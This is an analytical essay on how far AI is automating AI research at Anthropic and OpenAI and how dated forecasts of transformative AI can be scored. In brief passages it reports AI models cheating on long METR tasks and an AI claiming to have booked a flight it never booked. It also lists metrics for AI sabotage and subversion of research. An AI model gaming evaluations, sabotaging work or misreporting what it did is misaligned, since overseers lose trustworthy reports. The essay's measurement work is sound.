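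The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much human work AI has replaced. If engineers merge eight times as much code as before and people write a fifth of it, people still write 1.6 times as much as they did. The true figure is probably lower, since some employees have stopped writing code altogether, but much of Claude's code must be additional. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done this work, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of work.

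In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%.

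None of the work reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The writer Ramez Naam concluded in September that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat.

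### Doing research and directing it

AI does best when someone else has defined success. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The solution also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

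The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's next step and the researcher's. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The increase is evidence of progress, but the win rates don't fairly compare the models with people, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better.

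An independent test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit Anthropic's view that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

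Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This argument is plausible for the next few models, but it would be a poor guide to the longer run if this kind of work stops producing gains and progress needs a new idea.

### Why a high share can mean a small speed-up

Under Amdahl's law, the formula for the effect of bottlenecks, how much AI speeds up research overall depends on the share of working time it takes over and how much faster it does that work.

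| Share of working time that AI takes over | Three times faster | Ten times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research, AI would have to do half the work instantly, or more than half if it took any time.

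Anthropic's 26% doesn't belong in the formula because it isn't a share of working time. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 records and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

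A count of tasks doesn't show how long each task would have taken without AI or whether other work had to wait for it, and the formula requires both. The count can also include work that people take on only because AI has made it easy, like the 800 fixes. And people still spend time supervising the tasks that Claude leads.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may also overstate how much Claude's ability changed. If Claude improved steadily, many similar tasks could have crossed the line between "collaborates" and "leads" at about the same time. The ratings may also be wrong, because a Claude model assigned them, and if it overrates Claude's independence, it would do so consistently. Anthropic could check this by asking outside researchers to rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

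### How much faster Anthropic has become

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR estimated a larger speedup in findings published on 5 November, after its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff.

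METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores shows a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

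A company can also speed up by hiring people or buying more computing power, so a faster pace doesn't by itself show research uplift. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested in May that one strong result might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain.

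These estimates imply an uplift of about 1.7. If Anthropic is moving at 2.0 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI, and 2.0 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. The same calculation gives an uplift of 1.2 to 2.1 for METR's full range of 1.3 to 3. Total uplift would be somewhat higher, because researchers were already getting some help from AI in 2024 and 2025.

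An uplift of 1.7 is consistent with the literal wording of Anthropic's August statement, which compared the company's research with what it could do without AI rather than with its past research. But METR also read the private version of the August report, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

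The uplift also implies that the 26% probably understates AI's contribution. Research that goes 1.7 times as fast takes 41% less time. Even if the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now take none, people must also be saving the other 15 percentage points on tasks where Claude only collaborates.

### How far to trust the estimate

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removals make the work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but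 thinks it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

The acceleration also depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report released with it, had put the acceleration without the newest models at 1.7 times rather than 1.9. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

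Public data fit that reading. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. If Anthropic's internal acceleration is real and lasts, either the public trend should steepen as the company releases the new models, or the gap between internal and public models should widen. Outsiders can at least observe whether the public trend steepens.

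METR gives two more reasons its estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate how much the models have improved in general. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

Employees give much higher figures for their own productivity. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. By October, people who used the best internal model estimated around 12 times as much. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for counting a missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample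 and more detailed answer options.

The employees could be roughly right even if the company as a whole has sped up far less. If people do their own part of the research 12 times faster and the overall uplift is 1.7, Amdahl's law implies that their part would have taken about 45% of the time without AI. The other 55% would be steps that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues on standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone more than double the output of individual researchers at Anthropic. This claim is more cautious than the poll results and easier to believe.

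### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI speeds up research a lot, progress may not keep accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose every new generation of models makes research 30% faster but takes 50% more research to develop. Each generation then takes 1.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.15, times as long as the one before, so progress slows even though AI helps more and more. If every generation made research 70% faster instead, each would take only about 0.88 times as long as the last, and progress would accelerate.

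*When AI Builds AI*, Toner and colleagues' report on the CSET workshop, describes both outcomes and two others that depend on what people still have to do.

| Model of automation | Share of research done by AI | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Rises towards 100% | Accelerates as improvements build on one another |
| Fizzle | Rises | Levels off early, because improvements get too hard to find |
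| Amdahl's law | Rises, then stops at tasks AI can't do | Faster, but manageable |
| Expanding pie | Rises on existing tasks while people find new ones | Possibly very fast, with people still central |

All four forecasts begin with AI doing a growing share of research, so the figures of 80% and 26% can't distinguish between them. METR's result is more useful because it measures pace. A doubling within a year counts against an early fizzle but fits the other three.

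Human review and computing power are among the factors that might limit research. At Anthropic, people already struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company now also has Claude check proposed changes. When Anthropic ran this check on its old code, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This shows how quickly a constraint on review can ease, although Claude would have missed most of those bugs.

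Computing power may be harder to replace than human labor. If an experiment needs a thousand chips for a week, having ten times as many ideas doesn't make it finish sooner. More capable AI might choose better experiments or find ways to make them smaller, but researchers disagree about how much computing power this could save.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The conclusion also covers only a year, so it doesn't rule out progress stalling later.

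### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known public measure of how much work AI could take over. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths of task, in human working time, that it completes 50% and 80% of the time.

In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

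Longer horizons have become hard to measure because few tasks are long enough. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, long tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate. For example, if METR wanted 50 tasks of 40 hours each and had three experts attempt each one, it would need 150 weeks of skilled work. With so few long tasks, a handful of successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's range for the public frontier in early 2026 as 5 to 61 hours.

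Cheating is another source of error and may make the longest time horizons too high. METR reviewed the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

The 80% horizon was about an hour and a half, an eighth of the 50% horizon. It may be the better guide to research, because someone who hands over a task that AI fails half the time has to check every result carefully. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates. The eightfold gap is three doublings, so if both double every four months, AI will complete tasks of any given length 80% of the time about a year after it can complete them half the time.

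Neither horizon measures research uplift. METR's tasks have clear instructions and scorable results, while research often has neither. Toner and colleagues call such work "messy" and note that evaluations contain very little of it. A long horizon on clean tasks is therefore compatible with the Amdahl's law model, in which AI does the engineering and people remain the bottleneck.

### What else to measure

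*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Two of them, benchmarks and staff surveys, are already common. Four others concern oversight: whether a company's safeguards would catch sabotage by AI, how readily models misbehave in tests, how often AI's work has defects, and how often AI actually tries to subvert research. The remaining eight could help test the two forecasts.

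| Metric | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | How fast research is progressing | Doesn't show whether AI is the cause |
| Trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | Expensive; depends on the people's skill |
| How researchers spend their time | A move from doing research to directing and checking AI | Privacy; misses thinking away from a screen |
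| AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | Whether AI has begun to direct research | Depends on subjective answers |
| Number of researchers | Whether companies need fewer people | May rise until automation is complete |
| Computing power that AI agents use inside the company | How much work agents do | Also changes with efficiency and customer demand |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Machines taking over from people | Also rises with chip prices and larger training runs |
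| Actions that AI may take without approval | How much people trust AI to do alone | Practice may differ from the rules |

Chan and colleagues warn that the share of automated work could be high for years while one human task limits the pace of research. Automating that task might then accelerate research dramatically while barely changing the metrics. If automated work takes no time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 20 times when 95% of the work is automated and 100 times when 99% is. Anyone who waits for the share to reach 99% will therefore get very little warning.

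A record of how researchers spend their time would fill the most important gap. Software could log the hours they spend on each kind of task, and companies could combine that with estimates of how long the same work took before. The result would be much closer than Anthropic's 26% to the share of working time needed to apply Amdahl's law.

Most of these metrics depend on the companies' cooperation, and a company may have reasons to exaggerate automation to investors or understate it to regulators. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could check the figures, but the public would benefit only if they were free to publish their findings.

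Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away unwelcome results. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a basic lack of intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames poor software. If AI automates more tasks, the person who expects slow progress can reply that these were the easy ones to define and check. This doubt is well founded for data on AI's share of the work. Data on pace leave less room for such explanations, but sceptics can already cite METR's caveat about easily verified tasks.

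### What size of uplift would count

Neither side has published how large an uplift would change its mind, but their arguments suggest some limits. Both agree that research will accelerate before strong AGI, but not dramatically, so an uplift of 1.7 is compatible with the normal-technology view. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in a single year, and thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as thinking the company has already crossed it. But a single doubling could come from one set of tasks that suited AI unusually well.

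An uplift of 3 or more, sustained for a year, would be much harder to fit into the normal-technology forecast. AI would have removed at least two thirds of the time research takes, including much of the time spent on experiments, reviews and decisions, which should have become bottlenecks under that forecast. An uplift of 10 would leave a tenth of the time. The table gives invented probabilities for the average uplift at a leading company in 2028, to show how such results might count as evidence.

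| Average uplift in 2028 | Transformative-AI forecast | Normal-technology forecast | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
| 1.5 to 3 | 50% | 65% | 0.77 |
| 3 to 10 | 30% | 4.5% | 6.7 |
| Above 10 | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |

METR's implied uplift of 1.7 favours the transformative-AI forecast because it came early, in late 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in the CSET workshop, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the uplift stayed at 1.7 until 2028, it would slightly favour the normal-technology forecast. Given the wide range and the missing evidence, the current figure is only modest support for the transformative-AI forecast.

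A high uplift would count fully in favor of the transformative-AI forecast only if outside evaluators confirmed it and the models improved at messy work as well as at benchmarks. AI would need to be doing nearly all the research already for a low uplift to count fully against the forecast. If Claude led 95% of Anthropic's research by 2028 and the uplift was still below 2, it would be hard to keep expecting an explosion from automating the last few percent, unless someone could name the remaining human task and explain why AI was about to take it over.

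## Predictions that fall due between 2027 and 2030

Some dated predictions from forecasters of transformative AI have already come due. In a 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the essay's predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but that those about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. This is only one essay, but its record fits their view that AI's abilities are easier to predict than its effects.

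### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* contains much more that can be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project scored 15 numerical predictions by how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. A score of 100% means that reality kept up, and 50% means that it moved half as fast. The average by category was about 65%. A simple average of all 15 would have been 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which the group thought deserved less weight.

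| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among top American companies |

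The best SWE-bench score had started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the expected amount. The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which prediction one uses. Progress was 104% as fast as a central run of the authors' model predicted, but only 66% as fast as predicted by the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. A strict grader would use 66%, because readers saw that graph.

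A pace can be turned into a date:

new date = April 2025 + (date in the scenario − April 2025) ÷ pace.

*AI 2027* has AI take over all coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months and happen in late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

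This calculation assumes that real progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's speed. But the scenario puts most of the change in 2027, after AI has begun to automate research. Its predictions for 2025 describe a fairly ordinary year of progress, and someone who expected no later acceleration could have made many of them. A good score for 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the part of the scenario that people dispute.

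In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At 75%, AI would take over coding in mid-2027. Some of the increase may be because they stopped scoring the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and some predictions about computing power. The AI Futures Project also listed predictions that had missed. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and the leading American companies had not reached the level of security it predicted.

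Research uplift shows how unstable the grades can be. In February it scored 17%, one of the weakest results, according to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently from one of the graders. The score was low mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an uplift that large by November was less than 4%.

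Measuring pace has an advantage over marking predictions right or wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, and marks it "False". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, from a different model, about nine months after the deadline. Someone who had called McLau's forecast absurd would have scored better than him for 2025, despite having a worse idea of what was coming.

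### Benchmarks that both sides expected AI to beat

Both groups of authors wrote in Asterisk in November 2025 that AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They meant that a single system could outscore the best human experts, under each benchmark's own rules, on every capability test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought AI could saturate even ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI.

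AI is well on the way to saturating the ARC-AGI benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a verified score of 97.5% on the first version in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On the third version, the best AI score was about 0.5% when the foundation released it in March 2026. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. People can solve every puzzle in this version, so AI has nearly saturated it only if the 99.9% result counts.

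SWE-bench Verified may never give a clear answer. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those tests would also reject correct solutions from human experts, so the essay's comparison with people would still be valid despite that flaw. But the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which gives the models an advantage over people seeing those problems for the first time.

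Both sides expected SWE-bench saturation, so it has a likelihood ratio of about one whenever it arrives. They disagree about how it will affect jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect an AI to start replacing software engineers just because it has superhuman SWE-bench scores, and they think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Employment of software engineers in the two years after saturation would therefore be more informative than the scores.

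### A calendar

Narayanan and Kapoor have published almost no probabilities, so most entries in the normal-technology column follow from their arguments. The last three rows use median forecasts from the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who belong to neither camp. In each, the first forecast assumes the survey's rapid scenario and the second is the overall forecast.

| Due | Observation | Transformative-AI forecast | Normal-technology forecast | Who measures it, and when | How well it separates them |
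|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | The world looks much as it did in 2025 | Not inside the AI companies | Yes | No agreed measure | Poorly as worded |
| End of 2027 | AI can replace a company's AI researchers | Likely, without a deliberate slowdown | Very unlikely | AI companies and outside evaluators; no set date | Very well |
| End of 2027 | AI passes the Marcus–Brundage tasks | More likely | Less likely | The bet's judges; early 2028 | Moderately |
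| 2027 or 2028 | AI saturates the benchmarks of 2025 | Possible | Possible | Benchmark owners; continuously | Not at all |
| March 2028 | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | Likely | Unlikely, if it needs no people | OpenAI; no set date | Well, if outsiders confirm it |
| Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | Automated coder | About even odds in April 2026, higher now | Later | AI companies; no set date | Moderately |
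| Early 2029 | People still do most jobs | Yes in 2025, doubtful now | Yes | Bureau of Labor Statistics; monthly | Well |
| Early 2029 | AI can't independently discover new science | Yes in 2025, doubtful now | Yes | Expert review; no set date | Moderately |
| End of 2029 | AI still fails at simple online tasks | Would not be surprising | Would not be surprising | Nobody yet | Poorly |
| End of 2029 | Productivity has grown by over 1.8% a year | Yes | Probably | Bureau of Labor Statistics; early 2030 | Poorly |
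| Start of 2030 | GDP growth since 2025; labour-force participation | 3.3% a year; 59.1% | 2.5% a year; 61.0% | Official statistics; early 2030 | Poorly |
| 2030 | Share of work hours in which people use AI | 24% | 10% | Survey of workers; during 2030 | Well for capability, poorly for growth |
| End of 2030 | AI surpasses people at most tasks | Assumed | 14% chance | Expert judgement; early 2031 | Very well |

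Narayanan and Kapoor's answer that 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025" is hard to score. They gave it reluctantly, because they think forecasting by scenario makes sense only within the other side's worldview. They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", since people and institutions could still choose a very different future. If society ignores a prescription, that doesn't prove it wrong. Their answer could also be true of offices and hospitals at the end of 2027 even if AI had taken over research inside two or three companies, the main subject of *AI 2027*.

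Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, have a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. As people usually describe it, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks, which range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of that year, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The result could depend on whether a single system has to do all eight tasks, and on how high a standard the judges set for a novel or screenplay. A Brundage win would be strong evidence that AI had reached the top human level in very different fields, but a loss would be less informative, because AI could automate AI research without being able to write a prize-winning novel.

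In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail completely, according to Večernji list's *Vodeći stručnjak za umjetnu inteligenciju produljio rok mogućeg uništenja čovječanstva*, a Croatian news report. By November 2026, OpenAI said it was "making strong progress", The Indian Express reported. OpenAI defines the goal, measures it and announces the result, as it did with its research intern, so an announcement in March 2028 would be weak evidence by itself. An outside evaluator would need to find out what happens when OpenAI's researchers stop directing the system for a few weeks.

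Neither side would be surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The Asterisk article describes an AI that might get lost on the website, book nothing and then claim to have booked the flight, not one that merely picks an inconvenient departure time. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will probably fix such faults within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer, so this test should separate them better in the mid-2030s. To show with 95% confidence that an AI fails fewer than once in 1,000 bookings, a tester would need about 3,000 bookings without a failure.

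### When AI could take over coding

An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The last median arrival dates the forecasters stated in words are from April. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his own from late 2029 to mid-2028 and reported that Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Halstead gave an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030.

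No company is likely to face that choice, so the forecasters have to estimate the date from other measures. Their favourite is coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They assume that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months left = doubling time × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)).

Here *u* is the uplift today and *U* is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put *u* at 2, *U* at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The date is very sensitive to *u* and the doubling time.

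| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Date at which uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | November 2027 |
| 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The forecasters also extrapolated METR's time horizon and the revenue of AI companies, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they might have leaned towards their existing views. Extrapolating short trends can also give absurd results. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would equal the output of the whole world in early 2028.

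A reader of the August update made a more basic objection, that AI could make human programmers twenty times as productive and still be unable to work without them. The forecasters' full model partly addresses this by estimating the share of coding tasks AI can do alone, but the estimate still relies on uplift or another indirect measure. A company could test this directly by giving a few software projects to AI alone for three months and comparing the results with those of similar projects run by people.

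An automated coder would be only moderate evidence for the transformative-AI forecast, because both sides expect AI to do a growing share of AI development.

### The near-term disagreement that now exists

The joint essay in Asterisk said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* team only barely agreed. A year later, they no longer agree. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues say that an AI able to replace all of a company's AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That description is very close to the essay's definition of strong AGI, so the two camps now have the strongly held near-term disagreement they couldn't find at the 2025 workshop.

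The change makes the forecast much easier to test. Suppose the normal-technology forecast gives such an AI a 1% chance of arriving before 2028. If the date passes without it, the likelihood ratio is between 0.35 (0.35/0.99) and 0.66 (0.65/0.99). Someone who began at even odds between the November forecast and the normal-technology forecast would then give the November forecast a probability between 26% and 40%. That would be a substantial drop, and it would come within about a year. But the result would barely count against a forecast of strong AGI in 2035, so it would be much weaker evidence against the transformative-AI forecast in general.

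The November forecast uses several methods, but many of them depend on METR's finding about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the simple methods point to 2027, though one that extrapolates employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The authors published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. An earlier Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, put the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%.

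The forecasters deserve credit for publishing each change, but their score will depend on which version is used. If AI begins to replace researchers in 2029, the April forecasts will look accurate and the November one will look too early. Scoring every version separately would prevent the forecasters or their critics from picking the one that suits them.

### The productivity bet

Erik Brynjolfsson has a bet with Robert Gordon, an economist who has long argued that today's inventions do less for growth than those of a century ago. By the usual account, Brynjolfsson wins if US nonfarm productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s.

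By the third quarter of 2026, productivity had grown by 2.2% a year for 6.75 years. Leaving out compounding, which hardly changes the result, the sums are:

- growth needed over ten years: 10 × 1.8 = 18 points
- growth so far: 6.75 × 2.2 ≈ 14.9 points
- growth needed in the remaining 3.25 years: (18 − 14.9) ÷ 3.25 ≈ 1.0% a year.

Growth of 1% a year is below the 1.5% of the 2007–2019 business cycle, a rate economists considered disappointing. Brynjolfsson could therefore win even if AI raised productivity no further. Much of his lead also predates ChatGPT. The Productivity Institute's figures from May imply that about 6 of the first 13 points came in 2020, when pandemic layoffs pushed up measured productivity.

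Brynjolfsson's chance of winning depends little on whether AI has already raised growth. Suppose that yearly growth varies around its underlying rate with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. He then wins about 79% of the time if the underlying rate falls back to 1.5%, and about 97% of the time if it stays at 2.2%. A win would be only 1.2 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. A loss would be much stronger evidence, because it would be six or seven times as likely under the lower rate. But it would show only that growth had slowed, and a normal technology can also disappoint for a few years.

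A new bet could set a higher threshold, such as productivity growth of more than 4% a year across 2028 and 2029. If the underlying growth rate is 2.2%, that would happen only about 2% of the time. Growth that fast would be strong evidence of something unusual, although it might take another year or two to rule out an investment boom as the cause.

### When nothing happens

Most of the predictions in the calendar that separate the two forecasts are about events that are very unlikely under the normal-technology forecast and merely possible under the transformative-AI forecast. For example, an event might have a 2% chance of happening by 2030 under the first and a 40% chance under the second.

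- If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.02 = 20.
- If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.61.

An observer who started at even odds would give the transformative-AI forecast a 95% probability in the first case and 38% in the second. About six such misses would cancel one success.

Most of the misses in the calendar would not be independent, though. If AI proves unable to judge which experiments are worth running, OpenAI will not have an automated researcher in 2028, AI will not replace researchers at Anthropic, and GDP will not jump by 2030. These three misses should count as little more than one.

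A failed prediction is stronger evidence when the forecaster was more confident. Against the same 2%, a failed prediction has a likelihood ratio of 0.31 if it was made at 70% and 0.10 if it was made at 90%. The outcome should have little effect on the credibility of someone who says only that AI "could" transform the economy by 2030.

Readers can start updating on a forecast before its deadline. If a forecaster spreads a 40% chance evenly over four years, each year without the event is weak evidence against her forecast. The early years provide little evidence if she puts nearly all of the probability on the last year, so forecasters should publish a probability for each year as well as a median.

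### Pauses, recessions and changed measures

A deliberate pause in AI development could leave a test unresolved. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. The condition matters because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the leading AI companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

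A call for a slowdown shouldn't by itself void a forecast. Amodei called for one while METR was still examining Anthropic, as KSL notes, but METR found that the company had sped up. Question writers should therefore define what counts as a pause, such as a halt of at least 30 days in training a company's most capable models, since shorter interruptions are a normal part of training.

Cancelling every question that a pause affects would leave a set of tests drawn disproportionately from worlds where AI proved less capable. Governments and companies are more likely to stop development if AI is becoming dangerously capable, which is more likely under the transformative-AI forecast. It would be better to extend the deadline by the length of the pause and to record the last measurements before it began. If research was going five times as fast when the pause started, that is evidence even if no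 one finishes the test.

Whether a law interferes with a test depends on what is being tested. A limit on the computing power a company may use for training interferes with a test of how fast AI can improve. But a law requiring a doctor to approve AI's prescriptions does not interfere with a test of how fast AI is adopted, because the normal-technology forecast of slow adoption is based partly on laws changing slowly. If such laws delay AI in hospitals until 2040, the normal-technology forecast will have been right about hospitals.

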